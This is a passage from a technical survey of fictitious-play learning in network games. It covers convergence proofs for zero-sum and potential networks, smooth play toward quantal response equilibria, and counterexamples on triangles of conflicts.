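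In a two-player zero-sum game, any equilibrium strategy of one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy of the other. This can fail in a zero-sum network. In the triangle, "all heads" and "all tails" are both equilibria, but if player 1 shows tails while the others show heads, player 3 loses 2 and could win 2 by switching.

Equilibrium payoffs also need not be unique. In another example from Cai and colleagues, three players in a row each show heads or tails, but player 1 can only show heads. Player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if their faces match and pays 1 if they differ. Player 2 does the same against player 3. If player 2 shows tails and player 3 shows heads, the payoffs are −1, 0 and 1, and nobody can gain by switching. If player 2 instead mixes the two faces equally while player 3 still shows heads, the result is also an equilibrium, but everyone earns 0 on average. The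 best average player 3 can guarantee is 0, by mixing equally. In a two-player zero-sum game, a strategy with the best guarantee is always part of an equilibrium. Here it never is, because player 2 would respond by showing tails, and player 3 would then do better with heads.

The set of equilibria is still convex, so any average of two equilibria is an equilibrium. A coarse correlated equilibrium is a joint distribution over everyone's actions under which no player would gain by switching to one fixed action throughout. Cai and colleagues show that in a zero-sum network, the players' individual action frequencies under such a distribution still form a Nash equilibrium. Because payoffs add up edge by edge, a player's expected payoff from a fixed action depends only on the other players' frequencies. Setting each $w_i$ to player $i$'s average payoff therefore satisfies all the constraints of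 the linear program and gives a total of zero, which is optimal.

This already implies convergence for no-regret learning rules, under which a player earns, in the long run, at least as much per round as the best fixed action would have earned. If everyone uses such a rule, the record of play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria, so average play approaches the Nash equilibria. Exact fictitious play can have regret, so its convergence needs a separate proof.

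### Why exact play converges

Ewerhart and Valkanova prove that every zero-sum network has the fictitious-play property in continuous time. They track the product of $L$ and the elapsed time $t$.

Let $\mu_i(t)$ now be player $i$'s average play up to time $t$, and let $b_i(t)$ be player $i$'s current choice, which is a best response to the neighbours' averages from time 1 on. Since current choices are best responses, $L$ is the sum of the payoffs that they would earn against the averages. Write $C_j(t) = t\,\mu_j(t)$ for player $j$'s accumulated play, the integral of $b_j$ from 0 to $t$. Multiplying by $t$ gives

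$$t\,L(\mu(t)) = \sum_i \sum_{j \text{ next to } i} b_i(t)^{\top} A_{ij}\, C_j(t).$$

The right-hand side is the total payoff the players would have earned so far if each had always played their current choice against their neighbours' actual past play.

Now take a nearby time $t'$. The choice $b_i(t')$ was a best response at that time, so it did at least as well against the record as $b_i(t)$ would have done. Hence

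$$t'\,L(\mu(t')) \ge \sum_i \sum_{j} b_i(t)^{\top} A_{ij}\, C_j(t').$$

Subtracting this from the equation for time $t$ leaves

$$t\,L(\mu(t)) - t'\,L(\mu(t')) \le \sum_i \sum_{j} b_i(t)^{\top} A_{ij}\,\big[C_j(t) - C_j(t')\big].$$

Suppose $t'$ is earlier than $t$. Divide both sides by $t - t'$ and let $t'$ approach $t$. The bracket, divided by $t-t'$, becomes $b_j(t)$, so the right-hand side becomes the sum of all players' payoffs at time $t$, which is zero. The product $tL$ therefore cannot increase. If $t'$ is later than $t$, dividing by the negative number $t - t'$ reverses the inequality, and the same argument shows that $tL$ cannot decrease. (The limit may fail to exist at exceptional moments when choices jump, but these have total length zero and $tL$ changes at a bounded rate, so they make no difference.)

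So $tL$ is constant, and $L = C/t$ for some constant $C$. $L$ must therefore be zero at every limit point of the averages, so every limit point is a Nash equilibrium. With two players, $L$ is the function $W$ used to prove convergence in continuous time, and the equation $dW/ds = -W$ is equivalent to $tL$ being constant in ordinary time. Comparing two times also avoids differentiating a best response that jumps.

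In the triangle, $tL$ is four times the gap in total time on heads between the player who has shown heads the most and the player who has shown heads the least. Suppose player 1 has shown heads for 10 units of time more than player 3, with player 2 in between. Players 1 and 3 then show heads and player 2 shows tails, so the gap between players 1 and 3 stays at 10 while player 2 falls back. Once player 2 drops behind player 3, player 1 switches to tails and player 3 starts to catch up with player 1. Play repeats after six phases of 10 units each, and the leader is always 10 ahead of the player in last place. Each player shows heads for 30 of the 60 units in a cycle, so all three averages approach one half even though the actions cycle for ever.

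### Discrete rounds

In discrete rounds, players overshoot each switching point, so the product does not stay constant. In the first section's table for matching pennies, with $t$ replaced by the total weight in a tally, the product is 1 in the first round, 2 in the next two, 3 in the three after that and 4 from round 7. After $n$ runs it is about $n$, while the number of rounds is about $n^2/2$. So $L$ still goes to zero, though more slowly than $1/t$ (a later section covers speed).

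Ewerhart and Valkanova prove convergence in discrete rounds for every zero-sum network. No general theorem carries results over from continuous time, so the proof needs an extra condition: for any chosen distance, there must be a single time after which every continuous path is within that distance of the equilibrium set, wherever it started. The continuous-time proof provides this because $L$ has a maximum over all strategy profiles, and $C$ cannot exceed that maximum on any path. A 2006 theorem by Hofbauer and Sorin then gives convergence for the discrete process. Roughly, late rounds stay very close to some continuous path over any fixed interval of $s = \ln t$, and if the interval is long enough, every continuous path is near equilibrium by the end of it.

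The result generalises Robinson's theorem to networks. It also extends Sela's result for star networks by allowing any graph and any way of breaking ties, and by requiring only the network as a whole to be zero-sum.

It also rules out what happened to the pair who switched between A and B, who always earned less than they expected. Monderer and colleagues showed in 1997 that a player's expected payoff in fictitious play is never below the average payoff earned so far. Ewerhart and Valkanova combine this with their own theorem. In a zero-sum network, the players' expected payoffs sum to $L$, which goes to zero, and the payoffs they have earned sum to zero. Since nobody expects less than they have earned, the gap between expected and earned payoffs must shrink to zero for every player. In a two-player zero-sum game, each player's average payoff also approaches the value of the game. A network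 may have no such value, because different equilibria can give the same player different payoffs.

Park, Zhang and Ozdaglar (2023), in *Multi-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Networked Separable Interactions*, extend zero-sum networks to games whose payoffs depend on a state that changes with play. They prove that a form of fictitious play converges there too, but only for star networks.

### A zero-sum game that never settles

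Fictitious play may not converge in a zero-sum game with three or more players if the game is not a network of two-player games. Ewerhart and Valkanova take a game of Shapley's type between players 1 and 2 and make it zero-sum by adding a player 3, who has only one action and whose payoff is minus the sum of the other two's. Player 3 does not affect the others' payoffs, so players 1 and 2 can cycle as they do in the two-player game. Ewerhart and Valkanova report that they also found an example in which all three players have two actions each.

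The proof fails at the step that writes every player's payoff as a sum over edges. In a network game, player 3's payoff would be one amount that depends on player 1's action plus another that depends on player 2's, but here it depends on the combination of their actions. In the version of Shapley's game with zeros and ones, player 3's payoff is −1 at the six outcomes in the cycle and 0 at the other three.

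Suppose players 1 and 2 have each used all three numbers equally often and are now playing one of the six outcomes in the cycle. Together they are earning 1, so their terms in $tL$ grow at a combined rate of 1. In a network game, player 3's term would fall at the rate at which player 3 is currently paying, also 1, and the two changes would cancel. Here, player 3's term is $-t$ times the average payment player 3 would make if the other two chose independently with their past frequencies, and it falls at a rate of only 2/3. So $tL$ grows at a rate of 1/3, and $L$ need not approach zero. Player 3 actually pays more than this average because the choices of players 1 and 2 are correlated. In a network game, such correlation does not affect expected payoffs.

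### Conflicts with equal valuations

Some networks are not zero-sum but have the same best responses as a network that is. Ewerhart and Valkanova define a conflict as a two-player game in which each side's payoff is its chance of winning, times the value it puts on winning, minus the cost of its action. The two chances of winning add up to 1. Examples include auctions in which every bidder pays their bid, and Colonel Blotto games, in which two sides divide their forces among several battlefields. If actions are costly, the payoffs in a conflict do not add up to a constant, because higher costs reduce the total.

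Suppose two neighbours each value winning at 6. High effort costs 1 and low effort costs nothing. If both choose the same effort, each wins with probability 1/2. If their efforts differ, the one choosing high effort wins with probability 3/4. They therefore earn 3 each if both choose low and 2 each if both choose high. If one chooses high and the other low, they earn 3.5 and 1.5 respectively. Their combined payoffs in these three cases are 6, 4 and 5.

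Now suppose that each side receives the cost of the other's effort as a subsidy and pays a fixed fee of 3. The payoffs become 0 and 0 if the efforts are equal, and 0.5 and −0.5 if only one side chooses high, so the game is zero-sum. Neither side can affect the subsidy it receives or the fee it pays, so every best response is the same as before. In general, if $p$ is the first side's chance of winning, $v$ the shared valuation, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ the costs, the new payoffs are

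$$pv - c_1 + c_2 - \tfrac{v}{2} \quad \text{and} \quad (1-p)v - c_2 + c_1 - \tfrac{v}{2},$$

which sum to zero. If the two sides of every conflict in a network value winning equally, making this change on every edge produces a zero-sum network with the same learning paths. Fictitious play therefore converges. The valuation may differ from one conflict to another. If the two sides of a conflict value winning differently, convergence can fail on a graph with a cycle, as a later section explains.

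### Smooth play

Ewerhart and Valkanova conjectured that smooth fictitious play also converges in zero-sum networks, but did not study it. Hu and colleagues prove this for the larger class of weighted zero-sum networks, in which the payoffs sum to zero after multiplying each player's payoff by a positive constant $\omega_i$. The weights make little difference for exact players, because multiplying a player's payoffs by a positive constant doesn't change their best responses. For a smooth player, it has the same effect as changing $\beta$, so the proof has to account for the weights. The proof again assumes that everyone has the same belief $\mu_i$ about population $i$, which a later section relaxes.

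The old $L$ no longer works because it is usually positive at a QRE, where agents still choose worse actions some of the time. Hu and colleagues therefore measure how much each population could gain in the objective that smooth players maximise, which includes entropy:

$$\pi_i(y,\mu) = u_i(y,\mu) + \frac{1}{\beta}H(y).$$

Write $x_i$ for population $i$'s logit response to its beliefs. It is the only strategy that maximises $\pi_i$, and $V_i(\mu)$ is the maximum. The new Lyapunov function is

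$$L(\mu) = \sum_i \omega_i\big[V_i(\mu) - \pi_i(\mu_i,\mu)\big] = \sum_i \omega_i\Big[V_i(\mu) - \frac{1}{\beta}H(\mu_i)\Big].$$

As before, the second equality holds because the weighted payoffs at $\mu$ sum to zero. $L$ is never negative, and it is zero exactly when $\mu_i = x_i$ for every population, that is, at a QRE.

On the clock $s$, beliefs follow $d\mu_i/ds = x_i - \mu_i$. Consider first how $V_i$ changes. Since $x_i$ is already the maximiser, small changes in $x_i$ have no first-order effect on $V_i$, and only the changes in beliefs about the neighbours count:

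$$\frac{dV_i}{ds} = \sum_{j} x_i^{\top}A_{ij}(x_j - \mu_j).$$

Multiply by $\omega_i$ and sum over all populations. The terms with $x_i$ and $x_j$ add up to the total weighted payoff when everyone plays $x$, which is zero. What remains is minus the weighted sum of $u_i(x_i,\mu)$, and each $u_i(x_i,\mu)$ equals $V_i - H(x_i)/\beta$. So

$$\sum_i \omega_i\frac{dV_i}{ds} = -\sum_i \omega_i\Big[V_i - \frac{1}{\beta}H(x_i)\Big].$$

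Next comes the entropy term. Entropy is a concave function, so its graph lies below any tangent. Following the tangent at $\mu_i$ as far as $x_i$ gives

$$H(x_i) \le H(\mu_i) + \frac{dH(\mu_i)}{ds}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad -\frac{dH(\mu_i)}{ds} \le H(\mu_i) - H(x_i).$$

When the two parts are added, the terms in $H(x_i)$ cancel:

$$\frac{dL}{ds} \le -\sum_i \omega_i\Big[V_i - \frac{1}{\beta}H(\mu_i)\Big] = -L.$$

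$L$ therefore shrinks at least exponentially in $s$. After $t$ units of ordinary time, it is at most $(\lambda+1)/(\lambda+t+1)$ times its starting value. Hu and colleagues show only that $L$ keeps falling until it reaches zero, which is enough for convergence, but the same calculation also gives this bound.

There is only one QRE. Each $V_i$ is a maximum of functions that are linear in the beliefs about the neighbours, so it is convex, and $-H$ is strictly convex. $L$ is therefore strictly convex and can reach its minimum at only one point. At least one QRE exists, and $L$ is zero at every QRE, so there is exactly one, and beliefs converge to it from every starting point. Without the entropy term, $L$ is convex but not strictly convex, which is why a zero-sum network can have a segment of Nash equilibria. In the triangle, the Nash equilibria are the profiles in which everyone shows heads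 with the same probability, but in the only QRE that probability is one half.

The theorem also covers conflict networks in which the two sides of each conflict have equal valuations. The subsidies and fees add the same amount to the payoff of every action an agent can take, which does not change a logit response either.

Hu and colleagues tested the prediction of a unique limit on five populations in a line. Population 1 always plays H and population 5 always plays T. Agents in populations 2, 3 and 4 earn 1 for matching the next population in the line and lose 1 for mismatching it. These payoffs are reversed against the previous population. In every Nash equilibrium, populations 2 and 4 play T. Population 3 then earns 0 from either action, so it can play H with any probability. If population 3 plays H with probability $h$, population 2 earns $2 - 2h$ and population 4 earns $2h$.

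Each population had 1,000 agents, with $\lambda = 10$ and $\beta = 10$. The agents drew their initial beliefs at random, and Hu and colleagues varied the distributions from which population 3 drew its beliefs about populations 2 and 4. They ran 100 simulations for each choice of distributions. In every case population 3 ended up playing H with probability 0.5.

The logit formula gives the same answer. If population 3 plays H half the time, populations 2 and 4 each play H with probability $1/(1+e^{2\beta})$, or about two in a billion at $\beta = 10$. Population 3 then earns the same from both actions, so it plays each half the time. The simulation goes a little beyond the theorem's continuous-time setting because it used discrete rounds and agents with different beliefs.

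### Approaching a set and approaching a point

When a zero-sum network has many equilibria, the behavior of exact play near them depends on the game. The triangle has a segment of equilibria, but the averages approach one half from any start in which they are not all equal.

With exact players, the initial weights help determine whether the five-population line ends up at $h = 1$ or $h = 0$, and so whether population 4 or population 2 earns 2. Once populations 2 and 4 have settled on T, population 3's two actions earn the same payoff as each other in every round. The action with the higher accumulated payoff therefore stays ahead, and population 3 plays it forever.

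In other games, average play never approaches a single point. One example is the two-player game in which player 2 can opt out of matching pennies for a fixed fee of 1/4, so that player 1's share of heads keeps drifting between 1/4 and 3/4. Moon proves that player 1's average play cannot converge to a point, however the players break ties, under these conditions:

- Neither player has an action that some other strategy always beats.
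- Player 1's equilibrium strategies fill a region of positive size among all of player 1's mixed strategies.
- Every one of these equilibrium strategies uses all of player 1's actions.
- Player 1's average play starts outside the region, or player 1 starts with no record at all.

Player 2 then has a single equilibrium action. Like the fee, this action gives player 1 the same payoff whatever player 1 does, so player 1's average again cannot settle inside the region.

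Convergence to a point on the region's boundary is harder to rule out. Near such a point, player 2 sometimes deviates from the equilibrium action, and only these deviations change the ranking of player 1's actions. Moon shows that the deviations cannot reward all of player 1's actions equally on average, because a mixture that did so would be a second equilibrium strategy for player 2. The action furthest behind therefore trails by an amount at least proportional to the number of deviations, and each new deviation can close the gap by only a limited amount. If player 1's average converged to a point that uses every action, player 1 would have to keep returning to the trailing action, at intervals that are short relative to the time elapsed. In every interval, the number of deviations would then have to grow by a larger percentage than the number of rounds, so there would eventually be more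 deviations than rounds, which is impossible.

Moon notes that a player who does not know the payoffs might decide that learning is over once their own frequencies stop moving. In these games the frequencies never stop moving, although they approach the equilibrium set.

It is not known exactly which games behave like this. Moon simulated one game in which player 1's equilibrium strategies form only a line segment within a triangle of mixed strategies. Some simulations seemed to settle within 10,000 rounds, while others kept drifting.

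Smooth players also settle in the game with the fee, because it is zero-sum and so has only one QRE. At this QRE, player 1 shows heads half the time, and player 2 opts out with probability $1/(1+2e^{-\beta/4})$, which is about 0.86 at $\beta = 10$ and above 0.999 at $\beta = 40$. As $\beta$ grows, the QRE approaches one of the Nash equilibria, the midpoint of the range over which exact play drifts.

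## Does it reach equilibrium when neighbours share an interest?

Exact and smooth fictitious play also reach equilibrium on any graph if every edge game has an exact potential. A potential is a single function of everyone's actions. When one player changes action, the potential changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff, so any change that raises the player's own payoff also raises the potential.

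### From edges to the whole network

Hu and colleagues use a stag hunt as their example of coordination. Two agents each hunt stag or hare, and catching a stag takes both of them. Each cell gives the agent's payoff, the neighbour's payoff and the potential:

| | Neighbour hunts stag | Neighbour hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Agent hunts stag | 4, 4 (potential 1) | 0, 2 (potential −1) |
| Agent hunts hare | 2, 0 (potential −1) | 1, 1 (potential 0) |

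An agent who switches from hare to stag gains 2 if the neighbour hunts stag and loses 1 otherwise. The potential changes by the same amounts.

If three players at the corners of a triangle play this game with each other, the potentials of the three edges add up to 3 if everyone hunts stag, −1 if two do, −2 if one does and 0 if nobody does. If two players hunt stag and the third joins them, the third gains 2 on each of two edges, and the total also rises by 4, from −1 to 3.

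Ewerhart and Valkanova prove that this works on every graph. If $P_{ij}$ is the potential of the edge game between $i$ and $j$, the potential of the network is

$$P(x) = \sum_{\text{edges } ij} P_{ij}(x_i, x_j).$$

When player $i$ changes action, only the terms for $i$'s own edges change, each by $i$'s gain or loss on that edge. These changes add up to the change in $i$'s total payoff.

Conversely, if the whole network has an exact potential, so does every edge game. With everyone else's actions fixed, player $i$'s gain from switching actions can change when neighbour $j$ switches, and the size of that change depends only on the edge game between $i$ and $j$. The network's potential makes it equal to the change in $j$'s gain when $i$ switches, which is Monderer and Shapley's test for an exact potential in a two-player game. Exact potentials can therefore be checked edge by edge, whereas a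 network can be zero-sum even if none of its edge games is.

### Why exact play converges

For mixed strategies, let $P(\mu)$ be the expected potential when each player $i$ independently draws an action from $\mu_i$. Since $P$ is linear in each player's strategy, its rate of change on the clock $s$ is a sum with one term per player. If $\mu_{-i}$ stands for everyone's average play except $i$'s, then

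$$\frac{dP}{ds} = \sum_i \big[P(b_i,\mu_{-i}) - P(\mu)\big] = \sum_i \Big[\max_a u_i(a,\mu) - u_i(\mu_i,\mu)\Big] = L(\mu).$$

$L$ is again the sum of what each player could gain by changing strategy. In a zero-sum network, $L$ itself falls at rate $L$, whereas here $P$ rises at that rate.

$P$ has a maximum, so its total rise is finite. If $L$ kept returning to some level above zero, it would stay above half that level for at least a fixed time on each return, because the averages move at a limited speed on the clock $s$. Each return would then raise $P$ by at least a fixed amount, which can happen only finitely many times. $L$ therefore goes to zero, and every limit point of the averages is a Nash equilibrium. The argument doesn't depend on the graph or on how players break ties.

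Ewerhart and Valkanova get the result by combining their network potential with existing theorems for potential games, by Harris (1998) for continuous time and by Monderer and Shapley (1996) for discrete rounds. In discrete rounds, $P$ changes in round $t$ by about $L/(t+1)$, with an error of at most a constant times $1/(t+1)^2$. These errors have a finite sum over all rounds, so they cannot keep $L$ away from zero.

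The method that extended the zero-sum theorem to discrete rounds would not work here, because it requires a single time after which every continuous path is close to equilibrium. In the two-player stag hunt, players whose averages put probability 1/3 on stag are indifferent. They can stay at this mixed equilibrium for any length of time and then leave for one of the pure equilibria, so no such time exists.

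### Smooth play does not need a star

Hu and colleagues prove that smooth fictitious play converges in exact potential networks when the graph is a star. Ewerhart and Valkanova remark that convergence follows from the potential on any graph. If they are right, the star condition is unnecessary.

To check, add the entropy of each player's strategy to the potential:

$$F(\mu) = P(\mu) + \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_i H(\mu_i).$$

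Beliefs follow $d\mu_i/ds = x_i - \mu_i$, where $x_i$ is the logit response. Since $x_i$ and $\mu_i$ both sum to one, any term that is the same for all of a player's actions drops out of the rate of change of $F$. This leaves

$$\frac{dF}{ds} = \sum_i\sum_a \Big[u_{i,a} - \frac{1}{\beta}\ln \mu_{i,a}\Big](x_{i,a}-\mu_{i,a}).$$

By the logit rule, $u_{i,a}$ equals $(\ln x_{i,a})/\beta$ plus a constant that is the same for all of player $i$'s actions. That constant drops out too, so

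$$\frac{dF}{ds} = \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_i\sum_a \big(\ln x_{i,a} - \ln \mu_{i,a}\big)\big(x_{i,a}-\mu_{i,a}\big) \ge 0.$$

The two factors in each product have the same sign because the logarithm is increasing. $F$ therefore rises unless $x_i = \mu_i$ for every player, which happens only at a QRE. Since $F$ is bounded, every limit point of the beliefs is a QRE. If the QREs are isolated, beliefs converge to one of them, because they move continuously and cannot keep jumping between them.

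This calculation holds for any graph and agrees with an older theorem. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2002) show in *On the Global Convergence of Stochastic Fictitious Play* that in a potential game with any number of players, the potential minus a cost for each player's strategy rises along every path that is not at rest. For the logit response, this cost is $-H/\beta$, which gives $F$. An exact potential network is such a game, with one player at each vertex, so their theorem already covered it.

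The star condition is therefore not needed. It only affects how Hu and colleagues construct their Lyapunov function. For each centre, they add the common payoffs on its edges, the centre's entropy and the entropies of the outer players. On a star, this counts every edge and every player once and gives $F$. If every vertex of a triangle were treated as a centre, the sum would count each edge twice and each player's entropy three times, but the proof works again if each is counted once.

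The theorem allows play to reach different equilibria from different initial beliefs, as happens in the stag hunt on the triangle. At $\beta = 2$ this game has three QREs, in which everyone hunts stag with probability 0.02, 0.23 or almost 1. $F$ is about 0.03, −0.10 and 3.00 at these points. If all beliefs start at 0.2, $F$ rises to 0.03 and the players end up hunting hare. If all beliefs start at 0.3, $F$ rises to 3.00 and they end up hunting stag.

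### When players draw their actions at random

The belief equation leaves out sampling noise, which matters when there is one player at each vertex and each round adds a single random action to the tally. Hofbauer and Sandholm point out that a function that rises along every noiseless path may then not be enough to guarantee convergence. They describe a flow that runs clockwise around a circle and has a single rest point. Every noiseless path ends there, but noise can carry the process past the rest point and around the circle again, indefinitely.

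In potential games, small shocks cannot carry the process around a cycle of rest points if the random payoff shocks are smooth enough, as logit shocks are. This is because the values that $F$ takes at the rest points then have total length zero. With probability one, the limit points of the beliefs form a connected set of quantal response equilibria (QREs). If no QRE is degenerate, beliefs converge to a stable one.

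With two actions per player and little randomness (large $\beta$), the stable QREs are the ones near pure equilibria. Swenson and Poor (2019) prove in *Smooth Fictitious Play in N × 2 Potential Games* that, under these conditions, play converges with probability one to a neighbourhood of a pure equilibrium in almost all potential games. This is because a potential is linear in each player's own strategy, so a mixed equilibrium is typically a saddle of the potential rather than a peak. In the two-player stag hunt, the potential rises from the mixed equilibrium if both players shift towards stag, and falls if they shift in opposite directions. When $\beta$ is large, the entropy term is too weak to turn this saddle into a peak.

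"Almost all" here refers to potentials that can take any value at each combination of actions. With three players and two actions each, the potential has eight values. In a network, these must satisfy a linear equation, because the potential has no term that depends on all three actions together. Network games with three or more players are therefore a negligible fraction of all potential games, and could in principle all be exceptions. To apply the theorem to a particular network, one has to check that its equilibria are not degenerate.

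### Weighted potentials and regret matching

In a game with a weighted potential, player $i$'s gain from any change of action is a positive constant $w_i$ times the change in the potential. Dividing each player's payoffs by $w_i$ gives an exact potential network and doesn't affect exact players. For smooth players, the proof still works if $H(\mu_i)/(\beta w_i)$ replaces $H(\mu_i)/\beta$ in $F$.

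Each player must have the same weight on all edges. Suppose three players form a triangle. When players 1 and 2 coordinate, player 1 gains twice as much as player 2. Likewise, player 2 gains twice as much as player 3, and player 3 twice as much as player 1. Each edge game has a weighted potential, but the network as a whole does not. Doubling player 2's payoffs and quadrupling player 3's would equalise the gains on two edges, but equalising them on the third would require multiplying player 1's payoffs by eight, which would make the gains of players 1 and 2 unequal again. Learning can cycle in networks with such conflicting weights, as the next section shows.

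Hu, Hu and colleagues (2025) prove convergence for networks with one weighted potential in *Regret Minimization in Population Network Games*, using another learning rule, smooth regret matching. After each round, an agent computes how much more each action would have earned than the strategy it used. It averages these regrets over all past rounds and applies the logit rule to the averages. The agents' strategies approach a connected set of QREs on any graph, even if agents in the same population start with different regrets.

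The proof shows that, in the long run, strategies follow the equation for a third rule, smooth Q-learning, which Leonardos and Piliouras had already proved converges in weighted potential games. The regret-based rule also makes the same choices as smooth fictitious play, apart from the effect of their starting values. The payoff of the strategy an agent used lowers the regret for every action equally, so a logit choice depends only on each action's average past payoff. Since payoffs are linear in the neighbours' play, this average equals the action's payoff against their average past play, which is what a smooth fictitious player computes.

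Hu, Hu and colleagues' model averages an agent's payoff over its neighbours instead of summing it. If every edge game has an exact potential, the network then has a weighted potential in which each player's weight is one divided by its number of neighbours. They also state that every network whose edge games have a potential is a weighted potential network. This is true for exact potentials, but not if a player's weight varies from edge to edge.

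### Many equilibria, and some bad ones

Convergence does not mean that players do well. On the triangle, each player earns 8 when everyone hunts stag and 2 when everyone hunts hare, but both are equilibria. (Which of them a population reaches depends partly on its initial beliefs, as a later section explains.)

Randomness in agents' choices can eliminate the equilibrium with the highest payoffs. Hu, Hu and colleagues simulated a two-population stag hunt in which agents earn 10 each if both hunt stag and 5 each if both hunt hare. If one hunts stag and the other hare, the stag hunter earns 1 and the hare hunter earns 8. With a rationality parameter of 1, the only quantal response equilibrium (QRE) has agents hunting stag with probability about 0.02, and the simulated populations converged to it.

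Total payoffs can fall even as the potential rises. The two rise together if neighbours always receive the same payoff, because the potential is then half the total payoff. But suppose each player can take an action that gains them 1 and costs each neighbour 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and its potential is the number of players who take the action. Learning leads everyone to take it, which leaves each player with at least one neighbour worse off than if nobody had.

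Finding a pure equilibrium can also be hard. The pure equilibria are the combinations of actions at which no player can raise the potential by changing only their own action, so at least one always exists, where the potential is highest. For example, suppose radio transmitters each choose one of two channels, and neighbours interfere if they choose the same one. A pure equilibrium is then a division of the transmitters into two groups in which no transmitter can reduce its interference by switching. Letting transmitters switch one at a time whenever they gain will find one, but this may take an enormous number of steps in a large network with unequal levels of interference.

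Hu and colleagues cite proofs that finding a pure equilibrium in such networks is PLS-complete. A problem is in the class PLS if the goal is to find a solution that no small change can improve, and a computer can quickly check whether an improving change exists. An efficient algorithm for any PLS-complete problem could be used to solve every problem in PLS efficiently.

They give this hardness as a reason why learning in coordination networks generally needs extra conditions, but the hardness is compatible with convergence on every graph. The convergence theorems set no limit on the number of rounds, and a later section shows how slow learning can be. Also, at finite $\beta$, smooth play approaches a QRE, which may be far from any pure equilibrium.

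### A continuum of positions

The potential argument still works when the network has infinitely many positions. In *Graphon Design for Human-Machine Coordination under Bounded Rationality*, Wang, Phi and Vasconcelos (2026) place agents at every point of the interval from 0 to 1. A graphon $W(x,y)$, a symmetric function with values between 0 and 1, gives the strength of the connection between positions $x$ and $y$. Hunting stag earns $1-\theta$ against a stag hunter and $-\theta$ against a hare hunter, and hunting hare earns nothing. With $\theta = 1/3$, the gains from switching are one third of those in the first stag hunt above.

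Let $a(x)$ be the probability that the agent at $x$ hunts stag. The potential is an integral over all pairs of positions:

$$\Phi(a) = \iint W(x,y)\,a(x)\Big[\frac{a(y)}{2} - \theta\Big]\,dx\,dy.$$

The factor of one half is there because the integral counts every pair of stag hunters twice. Raising $a(x)$ changes $\Phi$ at the rate $\int W(x,y)(a(y)-\theta)\,dy$, which is how much more the agent at $x$ earns from stag than from hare.

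These agents keep no tally and revise their actions at random times, using a logit response to their neighbours' current play. Their equation has the same form as the belief equation on the clock $s$, with current play in place of beliefs. Wang and colleagues take convergence from an earlier theorem, but the function $F$ can also be used here. Adding the entropy at each position, divided by that position's $\beta$, and integrating gives a function that rises for the same reason as before.

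Behaviour cannot vary ever more finely from one position to the next without approaching a limit, because each agent responds to an average over all positions, which smooths out such variation. Without this averaging, such behaviour would be possible with infinitely many positions, even while a bounded function kept rising.

Let $D(x)$ be the total strength of the connections at position $x$. If $\beta(x)D(x)$ is below 4 by a fixed margin at every position, there is only one steady state. The slope of the logit response is at most $\beta(x)/4$, so if the largest difference between two profiles of play is $d > 0$, the responses to them differ by less than $d$, and the two profiles cannot both be steady states.

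The graph affects the outcome of play, but not whether play converges. Wang and colleagues give half the agents, labelled machines, a $\beta$ of 3.99 and the other half, labelled humans, a $\beta$ of 2. They set $\theta$ to 0.3 and allow half of all possible connections. If connections go first to pairs of machines and then to mixed pairs, 66 per cent of agents hunt stag in the steady state. The share is 62 per cent if connections are spread evenly, and 59 per cent if pairs of humans come first. Everyone hunting stag would maximise the potential in all three networks, but none of them comes close to that outcome at these values of $\beta$.

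## Why can learning fail to settle when the graph contains a cycle?

Some edge games are zero-sum, or have an exact potential, only after one player's payoffs are multiplied by a constant. Each player needs the same constant on every edge, because agents compare actions by their total payoff over all neighbours. Suitable constants always exist on a tree, which is a graph without cycles, but may not exist on a graph with a cycle. Ewerhart and Valkanova give two examples on triangles where no such constants exist and fictitious play cycles forever.

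### Rescaling along a path

Suppose three players are in a row, with a conflict on each edge. In each conflict, the lower-numbered player values winning at 6 and the other values it at 3. The subsidies and fees that turned conflicts with equal valuations into zero-sum games do not work here, because the total value of the two sides' winnings depends on who wins.

Doubling player 2's payoffs on both edges leaves player 2's best responses unchanged but raises player 2's valuations to 6 and 12, so the two players in the first conflict have equal valuations. Multiplying player 3's payoff by 4 then raises player 3's valuation from 3 to 12, which makes the valuations in the second conflict equal too. The rescaling also changes the players' costs, but the subsidies work for any costs. Each conflict in the network now has equal valuations, so fictitious play converges.

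Ewerhart and Valkanova apply the same procedure to every tree, starting from any player and working outward. Each new player has exactly one neighbour whose constant is already fixed, since two such neighbours would close a cycle, so one constant per player is enough. Networks of weighted potential games work the same way, with the weights in place of the valuations. Fictitious play therefore converges on any tree whose edge games are all conflicts or all weighted potential games, both in continuous time and in discrete rounds.

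Smooth play converges on these trees as well, because the proofs for weighted zero-sum and weighted potential networks allow each player a different constant.

### Closing the path

Suppose players 3 and 1 are also in conflict, and player 3 values winning at 6 while player 1 values it at 3. Player 3's constant of 4 scales its valuation to 24, so player 1 would need a constant of 8 instead of 1. The triangle with conflicting weights in the previous section led to the same contradiction.

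In general, if $v_{ij}$ is the value $i$ puts on winning against $j$, the constants must satisfy $c_i v_{ij} = c_j v_{ji}$ on every edge. Multiplying the three equations for a triangle cancels the constants and leaves

$$v_{12}\,v_{23}\,v_{31} = v_{21}\,v_{32}\,v_{13}.$$

Here the left side is 216 and the right side is 27. When the two products are equal around every cycle, rescaling works as it does on a tree. They would be equal, for example, if player 1 valued both conflicts at 6 and the other two players valued all of theirs at 3.

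Unequal products rule out this method of proof, but play may still settle. For example, if effort were so burdensome that low effort was always best, play would settle regardless of the valuations.

### A triangle of conflicts

Ewerhart and Valkanova's first counterexample uses these valuations. Each player values winning against the next player around the triangle at 6 and against the previous player at 3. High effort, H, costs 1 in each conflict, and low effort, L, costs nothing. If two players choose the same effort, each wins with probability 1/2. If their efforts differ, a player who chooses H wins with probability 3/4 against the next player and 2/3 against the previous one. The gain from choosing H instead of L is then:

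| | Neighbour chooses L | Neighbour chooses H |
|---|---|---|
| Against the next player | 1/2 | 0 |
| Against the previous player | −1/2 | −1/4 |

Let $r_i$ be the share of the past in which player $i$ chose H. Averaging over the neighbours' past play and adding the two edges gives player $i$ a total gain from H of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-r_{i+1}) - \tfrac{1}{2}(1-r_{i-1}) - \tfrac{1}{4}r_{i-1} = \tfrac{1}{4}\,(r_{i-1} - 2r_{i+1}).$$

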